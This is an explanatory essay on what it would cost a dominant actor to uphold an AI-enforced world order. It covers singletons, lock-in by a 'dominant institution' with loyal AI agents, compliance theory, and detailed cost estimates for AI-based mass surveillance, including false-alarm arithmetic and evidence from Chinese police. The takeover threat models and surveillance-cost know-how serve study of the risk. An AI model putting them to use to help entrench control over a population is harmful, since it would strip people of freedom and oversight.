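# The costs of sustaining an AI-enforced world order against resistance

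## An order imposed without consent, and why people comply

An AI-enforced order is a set of rules for the world that one dominant actor imposes and upholds mainly with AI systems. No such order exists. Writers on the long-term effects of AI take the possibility seriously because AI might give one government, company or group enough power to overrule everyone else, and might then do the watching, policing and fighting that rulers have always had to hire people to do. Many people living under such an order would never have agreed to it, and some would resist. The order's enforcement burden is the resources the ruler would have to spend, the things it would have to forbid and the risks it would have to run to stay in charge despite them.

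Political scientists, psychologists and economists have spent decades studying a smaller version of this problem, asking why people obey states and what rulers lose when people obey only out of fear. Their evidence comes from tax offices, police forces and twentieth-century dictatorships, so some of it carries over to a world with powerful AI and some probably doesn't.

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, estimates that the chance of "stable totalitarianism" over roughly the next century is below 1%, partly because its staff expect the rest of the world to resist. It describes the calculation as highly simplified. The estimate also covers only the worst case, since an AI-enforced order could be much milder than totalitarian rule and still lack anyone's consent.

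### A lead large enough to rule the world

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The definition does not depend on whether anyone agreed to the arrangement. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed out of sight.

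Bostrom suggested that a singleton could arise through technology if an agency used a decisive lead in AI to stop everyone else from catching up. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and power large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, finds the idea too loose and proposes a test. An actor has the advantage if it has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. The United States after 1945 shows why will matters. For some years it was the only country with practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several senior officers argued for a preventive war, but Eisenhower balked at the expected deaths, and the chance had mostly gone once the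 Soviet Union had bombers and missiles of its own.

There are decent reasons to doubt that AI will give anyone such a lead, and pimpale lists several. New weapons need physical experiments and power as well as intelligence, and secrets leak. The victim of an attack might still manage to fire a few nuclear missiles. If AI improves over months and years rather than hours, several projects may stay roughly level, and frightened rivals might sabotage the leader before it gets far enough ahead. The costs of an imposed order become relevant only if someone overcomes these obstacles. Even then, to meet pimpale's test, the holder of the advantage has to keep halting other people's research for as long as they are able to do it.

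In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) describe one form the victor might take. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and describe a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. It can produce any number of AI agents that stay loyal to it, and it tries to survive and keep its coercive power for as long as possible. They argue that no human or disloyal AI could overthrow it, and that it could last for millions of years. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, and discuss only briefly whether anyone would want to build it. They also grant that the steps in their argument about making AI systems loyal, and keeping them loyal, are less certain than the rest.

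Conquest alone doesn't make an order permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call permanence lock-in, and say a feature of humanity's long-term future is locked in at a given time if, before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run and, afterwards, only a much smaller set of possibilities has any non-trivial probability. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as the point where key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. The newer definition avoids that wording because it would require specifying who is unable to make the change. By this definition, a conqueror who defeats every rival has still locked in nothing if his regime has even odds of collapsing within a century and anything might follow it.

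### Consent, legitimacy and obedience

Consent is agreement to a ruler, given by a vote, a treaty or an oath. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, which may be mistaken, that the ruler is entitled to obedience. Compliance is doing what the ruler orders, for whatever reason, so even a prisoner who walks to his cell complies.

Compliance is an unreliable measure of legitimacy. *Why Do People Pay Taxes* (Harrington, 2021) treats paying tax as a way for citizens to consent to being governed, so a gap between the tax owed and the tax collected is a sign of a legitimacy problem as well as a loss of revenue. Large-scale evasion may well mean that people reject the rules, but full payment is much weaker evidence that they accept them. A system that deducts tax from every transaction will collect the same amount from willing and unwilling people, and an AI-enforced order could in principle have near-perfect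 compliance and no legitimacy.

Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, distinguish "value-based legitimacy", the sense of obligation to obey, from "behavioral legitimacy", the compliance that follows from it. They warn that legitimacy implies only that the populace acquiesces, and that governments have often used it to win support for morally dubious practices.

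Levi and colleagues note that a new government's success depends heavily on whether it can establish legitimacy among its citizens, which implies that a ruler who begins without consent might still gain legitimacy later. But such a ruler starts at a disadvantage, because people who had no say in setting a tax may feel they are paying tribute, and may come to see the government as what the sociologist Michael Hechter calls alien rule.

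### What resistance looks like

People who reject an order can act on that in very different ways:

- **Refusal.** They don't pay, register, report for work or follow instructions. In Tanzania and Uganda, taxes that most people thought grossly unjust led to widespread evasion.
- **Speech.** They criticise, mock, argue, or publish what the ruler would rather keep quiet.
- **Organised protest.** They do these things together, in public, so that each can see how many others agree.
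- **Sabotage.** They damage the machines, power supplies or software on which enforcement depends.
- **Exit.** They leave for somewhere the ruler doesn't control, which under a world order might have to mean space.
- **Building a rival.** They assemble an army, a state or an AI system strong enough to challenge the ruler.

A human ruler needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and can fall if enough of them refuse to cooperate. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if loyal AI systems did every task on which a dominant institution's survival depended, people couldn't seriously harm it by inaction and would have to do something actively destructive. They suggest, speculatively, that the institution would need really robust control only over extremely destructive capabilities and unauthorised travel to regions it doesn't yet govern. They also think it could prevent revolutions while still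 letting the population change the system by voting.

This is a strong point, and it removes most of the list for a ruler who only wants to survive. It helps much less if the ruler wants something from people. If the rules cover what people may build, publish or teach, every refusal is a breach that some enforcer has to notice and respond to, even if it doesn't threaten anyone's hold on power. The burden of enforcement therefore depends a great deal on how much the order demands.

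Exit and rivalry also check bad rulers. Bostrom notes that when a state today stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors can overtake it, other states can invade or intervene, some of its people can emigrate, foreign technology can filter in, and a more flourishing society elsewhere can offer a model for reform. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, and anyone who objected would have to do so from inside it.

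### Why willing obedience is cheap

Most working states depend on what the political scientist Margaret Levi called quasi-voluntary compliance. People choose to obey because they find the rules fair and expect others to obey too, though the state can still punish those who don't. Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) examines how states got people to pay taxes in republican Rome, in medieval France and England, and under the first British income tax. According to Levi and colleagues, the income tax became possible only once citizens were convinced that the money would go to the public treasury rather than into private pockets.

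Penalties deter would-be cheats, but Levi and colleagues think it more important that they reassure everyone else that cheats will not get away with it. Chileans pay more of their taxes than Argentines do, and one explanation is that Chile has a stronger and more independent tax administration. Enforcement and willingness to comply can support each other as long as people see the enforcement as even-handed.

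Rulers have to do more to secure compliance when people don't give it willingly. Levi and colleagues say that governments without legitimacy must spend more on monitoring and enforcement, and that those that rule mainly by coercion spend enormous resources on surveillance, rewards and punishments. They take these claims largely from earlier work. They tested a related claim themselves, using a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries. Respondents who saw their government as trustworthy and its procedures as fair were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. This fits the theory, but the evidence is a single round of interviews about what people say they would accept, so it can't show which way the causation runs. The survey also contains no figures on what enforcement cost.

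The best-known evidence on individuals comes from Chicago, where the psychologist Tom Tyler had interviewers telephone a random sample of 1,575 residents in the spring of 1984. The interviews lasted about twenty-five minutes and covered residents' views of the police and courts, their experiences with them, and how far they obeyed the law. A year later, the interviewers questioned a random 804 of them again. Following the same people let Tyler study how an encounter with the police or a court changed their attitudes, which nobody could ethically study by experiment. For that part he used only people with a personal stake in the encounter, 652 in the first wave and 291 in the second.

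Tyler reported in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people obeyed mainly because of their own moral standards and their sense that the authorities were legitimate. This challenged the common view that people decide whether to obey by weighing the gain from breaking a rule against the risk of punishment. Legitimacy depended mostly on whether people thought the authorities followed fair procedures. They judged fairness largely by things unconnected with who won, such as whether people got a chance to state their case.

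Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, an admiring review, has two reservations about Tyler's findings. The first is that other causal models might fit his data as well as his do, and the results from the smaller second wave most need replication. The second, more relevant here, is that the findings may hold only in stable, prosperous democracies. Revolutionaries tend to talk about who gets what and hardly mention procedure, and Hamilton suspects that when people are short enough of potatoes, letting them speak freely about potatoes will no longer gain the authorities time. The findings are also limited as evidence about imposed rule because everyone in the sample lived under the same elected governments. Tyler could observe the felt duty to obey rising and falling within a broadly accepted system, but not what happens when people never accepted the system.

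One part of Tyler's argument still applies well. In *Obeying the Law in America*, a later summary, he observes that murder is both illegal and, to most people, wrong, whereas many Americans see nothing wrong with copying software or ignoring parking laws. Even a ruler with no legitimacy would need little enforcement to get people to obey the rule against murder. But he would have to rely entirely on enforcement for rules specific to his order, such as a ban on research that people had always considered harmless.

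### A condition for compliance

A simple inequality ties these pieces together. A person complies when

L + B + pS ≥ G

where L is the duty the person feels to obey, B the benefits that come with obeying, p the chance of detection, S the penalty, and G what the person would gain by defiance. The product pS is the expected punishment. All the numbers that follow are invented, and serve only to show how the terms trade off.

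Suppose a person's gain from disobeying is G = 10 and the benefit of obeying is B = 2. If the person also feels a duty to obey, with a weight of 6, an expected punishment of 2 is enough to secure compliance. Without that duty, the ruler needs an expected punishment of 8, four times as much, even though the temptation and the benefit are unchanged. If the penalty is fixed at 20, the chance of detection has to rise from 10% to 40%.

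| Felt duty L | Required pS | Required chance of detection if S = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 5 | 25% |
| 0 | 8 | 40% |
| −3 | 11 | 55% |

The bottom row represents people who feel a duty to resist. There may be many of them under foreign or alien rule, and the ruler has to overcome their conscience as well as any temptation to disobey.

The terms aren't independent, which makes it harder to rule by threats. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, warn that regulating behaviour through threats can undermine people's own commitment to norms and authorities. Suppose each unit of expected punishment removes half a unit of felt duty. The person who began with L = 6 now needs 4 units of expected punishment to comply instead of 2, because duty falls to 4, and 4 + 2 + 4 = 10. If each unit removes a whole unit of duty, raising expected punishment achieves nothing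 until the duty is gone, and the ruler needs 8 units, as if the duty had never existed.

People also differ in how much it takes to deter them. A ruler who collects taxes can set pS for the typical person and tolerate some evasion. But if a single violation could be catastrophic, as with a ban on a weapon of mass destruction, he has to set pS high enough to deter the most determined person alive, or physically prevent the act. The main reason to think AI changes this calculation is that it could make detection cheaper, which would make it less expensive to raise p for every kind of rule.

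### Buying loyalty and buying fear

The economist Ronald Wintrobe looked at the same trade from the ruler's side. In his model, a dictator gets power from loyalty and repression, and has to divide his resources between them. *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (Wintrobe, 1990) considers two extreme types. The tinpot wants only to stay in office as cheaply as possible and enjoy the palaces and Mercedes-Benzes. The totalitarian wants as much power over the population as he can get.

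Tinpots and totalitarians respond to economic change in opposite ways. When the economy declines, the tinpot loses loyalty and increases repression to keep the minimum power he needs to stay in office. When it improves, he can ease off. The Shah of Iran made the classic tinpot mistake of relaxing repression when conditions worsened, according to *Purge to succeed*, a Times Higher Education review of Wintrobe's later book. For the totalitarian, growth raises loyalty, and he uses the extra security to increase his control. *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship* (Wintrobe, 2001) extends the pattern to two further types: "timocrats", who lower repression as the economy improves, and "tyrants", who raise it. If AI makes a ruler immensely rich, then, whether he eases repression will depend on what he wants.

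Dictators buy loyalty by overpaying for it, according to Caplan's (1999) review of Wintrobe's *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*. Supporters get more than they could earn elsewhere and would lose the premium if they proved disloyal. The method works better for a dictator than for a firm because his people have fewer opportunities outside the system he controls. Under a world order, they would have no outside opportunities. In a model by Capéau, which fits within Wintrobe's framework, a dictator funds both loyalty and repression from one export crop. He sets the domestic price high enough to keep the growers loyal, and the margin between that and the world price funds the repressive apparatus.

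Caplan's main criticism is that Wintrobe neglects the logic of collective action. If everyone enjoys a benefit whether or not they support the ruler, it gives nobody a selfish reason to support him. A rich AI-enforced order could face this problem if it tried to buy people off. Wealth that reaches everyone may earn gratitude, and so raise L, but it adds nothing to B unless the disobedient lose it. To take it from them, the ruler must first identify them, so losing the benefit becomes a penalty that depends on detection like the others. The same logic protects rulers, since one more dissident rarely changes the regime and usually gets hurt. Those who resist anyway tend to do so because they want to stand up for their beliefs, and money has little influence on them.

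A second drawback of repression is that a ruler whom everyone fears can't find out what people think of him, so he can't tell how safe he is. Wintrobe (1998) introduces this problem in *The Dictator's Dilemma* with the emperor Nero. Greek cities kept sending Nero their prizes for lyre playing, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) formalised this idea in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* In their model, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see whether the public cheers. People always cheer a popular ruler, but they may also cheer an unpopular one, and are more likely to do so the more repressive the regime is. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces, which is costly, though less so in a more repressive state. A challenge succeeds only if he is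 unpopular and hasn't mobilised them.

A cheering crowd is weaker evidence of a ruler's popularity when an unpopular ruler would be likely to get one too. Suppose both sides start out giving the ruler a 30% chance of being popular, and a popular ruler always gets cheers. If an unpopular ruler would get cheers only 10% of the time, a cheering crowd raises the estimate to 81%. If he would get them half the time, the estimate rises to 46%. If he would get them 90% of the time, it rises only to 32%, so the cheers provide almost no information.

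Under light repression, the opposition believes the applause and stays at home, so the ruler faces no dilemma. Under heavy repression, he mobilises every time, whether or not he needs to. Under moderate repression, a ruler who was unlikely to be popular in the first place gambles that the applause is sincere, while the opposition gambles that it isn't. Gehlbach and colleagues place Nicolae Ceauşescu in this middle case. In late 1989 the Romanian leader stepped onto a balcony expecting support from a crowd his own officials had assembled. The crowd jeered him, and he was dead within four days. A partly honest election can ease the ruler's position, because winning it persuades the opposition not to challenge him.

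An AI-enforced order would presumably rely heavily on enforcement. If its enforcement systems cost almost nothing to keep running, the ruler can leave them deployed permanently, without having to guess whether public support is sincere.

### Where the burden falls, and whether it grows

Over time the burden could shrink, stay constant or rise, depending mostly on L in the inequality. It shrinks if people come to accept the order, perhaps because it governs fairly or because later generations have known nothing else. As felt duty climbs from 0 to 6, the required threat falls from 8 back to 2. The burden stays constant if people obey indefinitely without ever believing in the order, so the ruler must keep up a threat of 8. It rises if repression creates opponents faster than it deters them, which pushes L below zero. Levi's work gives some reason to hope that the burden will shrink under a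 fair ruler, while Tyler and Mentovich's warning suggests how it might rise. Costs may also change for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that many of the costs of stability, such as setting up central enforcement of international agreements, are largely fixed and come early. After that, extra stability might add little cost, though they allow that other factors could raise the marginal cost instead.

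The burden also takes three forms, which don't rise and fall together. The most obvious is resources, meaning computing power, energy, weapons, and the wealth used to buy loyalty. The second is the risk that the ruler misjudges his subjects, trusts the wrong enforcers or misses a rival, and loses everything. The third is harm to the people under the order, who suffer punishment and fear and lose what they would otherwise have said, built or become. The ruler counts this harm only if he happens to care about it. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and, according to 80,000 Hours, murdered about a quarter of the population. The regime was no less terrible for however few resources that took.

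A ruler can often reduce one burden by accepting more of another. Keeping the security forces permanently mobilised lowers the risk of being caught unprepared, as Ceauşescu was, and may use few resources if the forces are machines. The people who live under them bear most of the remaining burden, even in years when nobody is planning to rebel.

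## Watching the population

Where people feel no duty to obey, the order depends on catching those who break its rules, and AI could make catching them much cheaper. Surveillance has five stages: capturing what people say and do, transcribing it into searchable form, screening it for signs of trouble, reviewing the suspicious cases, and intervening. Machines have handled much of the capture for decades. The later stages used to need more people than even the most determined police states could supply.

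### Watching by hand

The usual benchmark for surveillance without AI is the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. According to the BStU, the German agency that took over its files, the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial informers by 1988. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports the same number of informers for 1989, citing research by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs that raised an earlier estimate of 174,000. East Germany had about 16 million people, so roughly one in 176 worked for the Stasi full-time and one in 85 informed for it. At those ratios, a world of 8 billion would need about 46 million full-time employees and 95 million informers.

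Even the Stasi couldn't watch everyone constantly. A week has 168 hours and a working week about 40, so watching one person round the clock takes more than four full-time workers. If every Stasi employee had done nothing else, they could have kept about 22,000 people under continuous observation, or one East German in 740. The Stasi had to pick its targets and rely on informers for the rest. DW reports that the informers' main motive was political ideology. A ruler whom few people ever accepted would have fewer believers to recruit, so he would gain more than the Stasi did by replacing informers with machines.

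In *Guard Labor*, the economists Bowles and Jayadev (2004) estimated how much of a country's workforce upholds its rules and property claims instead of producing things. They counted workplace supervisors, police, private guards, court and prison staff, and the armed forces and their suppliers. They also counted prisoners and the unemployed, because in their model the threat of joining either group helps make everyone else comply. On this definition, guard labour made up 26.1% of the American labour force in 2002.

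The figure of a quarter overstates how much of Americans' work was watching others, because supervisors account for 15.7 percentage points of it and many of them also train people and solve technical problems. Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, used a different definition, occupations devoted to extracting work from others, and found a rise from 19.5% in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017. Counts of guards in the everyday sense can also include other workers. The news site Quartz, in *Is US inequality shown by the number of people who earn their living guarding other people's stuff?*, pointed out that the official category behind a later count by Bowles and Jayadev includes firefighters and animal-control officers.

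In 2002 guard labour ranged from a tenth of the labour force in Switzerland to more than a fifth in Britain and the United States, and it was larger where incomes were more unequal. Bowles and Jayadev suggest that inequalities people regard as illegitimate are expensive to sustain, which agrees with Levi's view of coercive government, though they stress that their correlations don't establish causes. The Swiss may also do informally what Americans pay someone to do. Bowles and Jayadev remark that an American kept awake by a neighbour's party is more likely to call the police than the neighbour.

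Bowles and Jayadev also describe a case of supervision by machine. In the 1980s American trucking companies fitted their vehicles with recorders that logged speed and idle time. Until then nobody could supervise a driver alone on the road, and companies had struggled to compete with drivers who owned their trucks and paid for their own fuel. Drivers with recorders slowed down, even though companies saw the data only after the trip, and the owner-drivers lost market share. Bowles and Jayadev acknowledge that their measure of guard labour leaves out the people who made these devices. By the same logic, an order that relied on machines for surveillance would score low on guard labour however close the surveillance was.

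### Which stages AI makes cheap

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the most complete design for watching everyone. He was asking how civilisation could survive the discovery of a very easy way to destroy a city, and he acknowledged that such surveillance could also help despots put down rebellions. He called the design the "High-tech Panopticon", a deliberately Orwellian name. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings in real time. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a human "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, request a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may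 remove the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own, which would include most buildings and vehicles.

Collecting data about people was cheap even before AI. Phones record where people go, cards record what they buy, and governments can often buy this data. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a legal analysis from July 2026, several branches of the US military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing history. But commercial data can miss two people who leave their phones at home and go for a walk. Forcing everyone to wear a freedom tag would close this gap, but the order would then have to enforce that rule on every person alive, every day. A ruler worried about rival AI would also have to watch computing hardware, which poses different problems.

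AI has changed transcription and screening the most. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records where someone went and whom they met, from spying, which records what they said. Computers made surveillance cheap years ago, but he argues that spying stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them. Software could search for forbidden words, but people easily got round it. Language models can summarise a conversation, sort millions of conversations by topic, and find everyone who gave similar instructions to a group, which helps expose an organisation's structure.

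Stored recordings also let a ruler investigate past conversations. Someone tailing a suspect has to be in place before a meeting happens, but a ruler with an archive can learn of a plot today and look up everyone the plotter spoke to last year, even if he suspected no one at the time. Anyone planning resistance therefore has to worry about how future software will interpret what they say now.

Review is partly automated at best. A model can recheck another model's alarms, but Bostrom kept humans in this role, with AI and other humans checking them for abuse. (Whether any of these watchers would stay loyal is a separate problem.) Intervention still needs force. Speaking to a wearer through the tag costs almost nothing, and in Bostrom's account most wearers would stop when told to. Stopping the rest takes a police officer or a machine that can do the same job. Early warnings would reduce the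 number of arrests, but they work only because an arrest can follow.

### Three estimates of the bill

Bostrom observed that if monitoring one person came to cost about $140 a year, everyone in the world could be watched continuously for less than 1% of world GDP. At that price, monitoring the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.1 trillion. That was about 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion), slightly over his limit, but 0.8% at purchasing-power rates (around $135 trillion), which adjust for lower prices in poorer countries. Purchasing-power rates are more suitable for the wages of local officers, and market rates for cameras and chips, which every country buys at similar prices. The world economy has grown since 2019, so monitoring 8 billion people at $140 each would now cost close to 1% of world output at market rates.

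The $140 is a hypothetical price, and Bostrom doesn't break it down. If half of it pays for people, and each officer costs $14,000 a year, roughly the world's output per person, it buys one officer for every 200 people, a slightly lower ratio than the Stasi's full-time staff. Allowing for shifts, one officer is on duty for every 840 people, so each person gets about 1.7 minutes of human attention a day. The other $70 would have to pay for machines that clear nearly everything else without human help.

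A far more expensive arrangement would give each person their own AI watcher. *AGI and Lock-in* considers this as an extreme case, well beyond what Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an order would need. They start from the roughly $10 an hour it cost in 2022 to rent eight A100s, AI chips that together probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain. At that price, one watcher would cost $87,600 a year and 8 billion would cost about $700 trillion, around six times what the world produces annually. The chips that existed then would also have been enough for a few million watchers at most.

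They expect the price to fall, because the cost of computation has historically dropped by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After ten years, the bill would still be $117 trillion at the slow rate, or all of today's world output, but only $2.3 trillion at the fast rate. To reach Bostrom's $140 a person, the price would have to fall about 630-fold, which would take 11 years at the fast rate and 36 at the slow one. They note that current hardware is nearing physical limits, which favours the slow rate, but they also think AGI could speed up technical progress and make the world much richer, so the order would pay a smaller bill from a larger income. These figures cover only the hardware, and assume that someone has software able to use it as well as a person uses a brain.

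The third scheme only screens speech. An adult says about 16,000 words a day, or about 20,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process and developers charge for. Over a year, that is 7.3 million tokens. In recent years developers have charged from around ten cents per million tokens read, for small models, to several dollars for their strongest ones. At ten cents, reading everything a person says costs 73 cents a year, and covering 8 billion people costs $5.8 billion. At $5, it costs $36.50 per person and $292 billion in total. Screening speech would cost more than the Panopticon only if the price exceeded $19 per million tokens, so the ruler's choice of model has little bearing on which scheme is cheaper.

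| Scheme | Cost per person a year | Cost for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| High-tech Panopticon, at Bostrom's hypothetical price | $140 | $1.1 trillion |
| One human-level AI watcher each, at 2022 prices | $87,600 | $700 trillion |
| The same watchers after a decade of falling prices | $292 to $14,600 | $2.3 to $117 trillion |
| Language model reading all speech, at $0.10 to $5 per million tokens | $0.73 to $36.50 | $5.8 to $292 billion |

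The speech estimate leaves out transcription and memory, each of which could cost more than the reading itself. At 150 words a minute, 16,000 words take about 1.8 hours to say. Assuming transcription costs ten cents per hour of speech, it would cost about $65 a person a year, or $520 billion for the whole population. Memory matters because a plot may take months without any single day's talk looking suspicious. If the model rereads each person's last thirty days every evening, the reading cost rises thirtyfold, to between $175 billion and $8.8 trillion. A cheaper system would keep short summaries and reread the originals only when something in the summaries looked odd, but the summaries might leave out the detail that mattered.

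Monitoring conversations would miss someone who works alone and says nothing, which is why Bostrom's tag has cameras. But a ruler who mainly wants to know what people are saying to one another could probably find out for well under 1% of world output, using existing technology that the Stasi could not have bought at any price.

### False alarms

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a population of 8 billion, that is at least 8,000 people. Suppose a screening system catches all of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which would be impressive for software that judges human intentions. Each screening of the population would still flag about 8 million innocent people, and only about one in a thousand flags would be correct.

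At five minutes each, checking 8 million alarms a day would occupy about 120,000 full-time officers, only a third more than the Stasi employed to watch East Germany. Accuracy is the harder problem, because an officer can establish only so much in five minutes. If the officers correctly clear 99% of the innocent, someone must still visit 80,000 innocent people a day, or 29 million a year. Bostrom mentions an alternative in which 100 randomly chosen citizens watch each anonymised feed, and the authorities see it if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look. With this many alarms, that would require 800 million viewings a day, or one for every ten people on Earth.

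Errors also accumulate when screening is daily. If they fell at random, an innocent person would have a 31% chance of at least one false alarm within a year and a 97% chance within ten. Real errors would cluster on the same people, because whatever made a chemist's shopping look suspicious on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday. False alarms would therefore fall repeatedly on a smaller group.

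The more frightened a society is, the more of this it would put up with. Bostrom expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would put 800,000 innocent people in prison. To stay within this ratio after screening the world's 8 billion people once, a system that jailed everyone it flagged could wrongly flag no more than one person in 10,000. If it screened everyone daily for a year and its errors were random, the limit would be about one error in 3.65 million screenings.

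A second test could reduce the number of false alarms. If it also has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, then 8 million false alarms shrink to 8,000. But two models that learned from similar data will tend to flag the same innocent people. Requiring both tests also lets more guilty people through. If each test catches 90% of plotters and an arrest requires both, 1,520 of the 8,000 plotters escape arrest, which is far too many if any one of them could destroy a city.

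The system's alarms are far more reliable when the offence is common. Suppose the order bans criticism of the ruler and a tenth of humanity breaks the ban. The same system, with the same 0.1% error rate, now flags 800 million offenders and about 7 million innocent people, so more than 99% of its alarms are correct. The ruler must then decide what to do with 800 million offenders. Mass screening is therefore much better at identifying ordinary dissenters than at finding the rare person who might kill millions, although stopping that person is the strongest justification offered for it.

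Watching fewer people would reduce false alarms. Bostrom suggests that only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear tags. If a list of 80 million contained every plotter, each pass would produce 80,000 false alarms instead of 8 million. But someone would still have to compile the list, presumably through some cheaper screening of everybody, and the plotters it missed would not be tagged.

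### What Chinese police bought after unrest

The best quantitative evidence that AI surveillance helps a ruler comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether local authorities buy facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether it then works. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events extracted from news reports. They also searched nearly 3 million government procurement contracts and identified 28,023 that public-security bodies, such as police departments, had signed with facial-recognition firms. In one, from 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

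Researchers compared each prefecture, a unit of local government, with itself over time, and allowed for nationwide changes from one quarter to the next. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases of facial recognition in the following quarter rose by 0.20 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 of a contract against an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest and jumped just after it, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

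Something else, such as a local economic slump, might still have driven both the unrest and the spending. To address this, the researchers looked at unrest that the weather helped to cause. Thunder over a town on a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China may affect whether its residents protest too, but it has no obvious effect on what the police order three months later. This method gave a larger response of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The exact size is uncertain because it depends on how the data are randomly split, and the median across 100 splits was 0.24.

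Beraja and colleagues again used the weather to test whether the technology worked. Weather that normally brings people onto the streets led to less unrest in prefectures that already had more public-security AI. AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought made no such difference, so the result is unlikely to be due just to these prefectures being richer or more advanced.

After unrest, police forces bought more high-resolution cameras. Forces that had acquired more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, which is some of the only direct evidence that AI at least partly replaces human enforcers. Two years after its first contract from a place with recent unrest, a supplier had produced about 49% more software, including commercial products. A ruler's spending on surveillance can therefore make the next generation of surveillance technology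 cheaper, and some of the money comes back as economic growth.

These results don't support a forecast for a world order. The contracts show what the police bought but give little information about how they used it. The study's main analysis leaves out purchases by central and provincial governments, and in Xinjiang, the region best known for intensive surveillance, the provincial government issued almost 40% of the public-security AI contracts. News reports from a country with censorship are an imperfect record of unrest, though the researchers found similar numbers in Radio Free Asia's reporting. Because the study compares prefectures, some of the missing protests may have taken place in neighbouring ones instead. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. They found that facial-recognition cameras made an already strong police state somewhat stronger,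 and these cameras can do much less than a model that follows conversations.

### Language models in government hands

There is less evidence on language models in state surveillance, and it is newer. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Anthropic had earlier supplied Claude under a contract that prohibited mass domestic surveillance, and it refused to drop the restriction. The Pentagon then moved to exclude the company from defence contracts, and Anthropic sued. Pentagon officials say the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans. But according to Just Security, the government doesn't count bulk data it buys from commercial brokers as surveillance, so the models could analyse that data without breaking any such ban.

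According to the same analysis, language models can work directly on reports, transcripts and posts. Older intelligence software linked records that shared a name or a phone number, and analysts had to sort the information into categories first. In recent studies, language models matched pseudonymous accounts to real LinkedIn profiles, identified some participants in interviews from which researchers had removed the identifying details, and inferred people's politics from text that never stated them. An analyst could ask a model who in a dataset is likely to attend a particular protest. During the Vietnam war, a US Army programme needed some 1,500 agents to keep files on about 100,000 Americans, but with the new tools a few people could now cover far more.

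These demonstrations show what the models can do. They don't establish that any government routinely uses language models to follow its population's conversations, or how well that would work on people who were trying to hide. Just Security also cites a study in which five models overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%, so a ruler can't cut false alarms simply by telling the system to report only high-confidence findings.

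Human review is supposed to catch such mistakes, but its record is poor. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems that governments have used, including the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China, Sfera in Russia, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a network of number-plate readers in the United States. They relied on public documents about secretive programmes, so their account is incomplete. In both democracies and autocracies, they found safeguards that failed because operators didn't follow them. Analysts may accept a system's alerts because, as Just Security points out, they may fear blame for ignoring a real threat more than for pursuing an innocent person. If reviewers approved even a tenth of the 8 million daily false alarms in the example above, police would have 800,000 innocent people to deal with every day.

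## Stopping others from building rival AI

A ruler can use cameras and language models to find people who plan to resist, but he also has to worry that they might build a rival AI. A rival AI is any AI system outside the ruler's control that could challenge his dominance or cause mass destruction. A few hundred dissidents who trained a capable AI system could run as many copies of it as their hardware allowed, and use them to develop weapons, hack computer systems or do further AI research.

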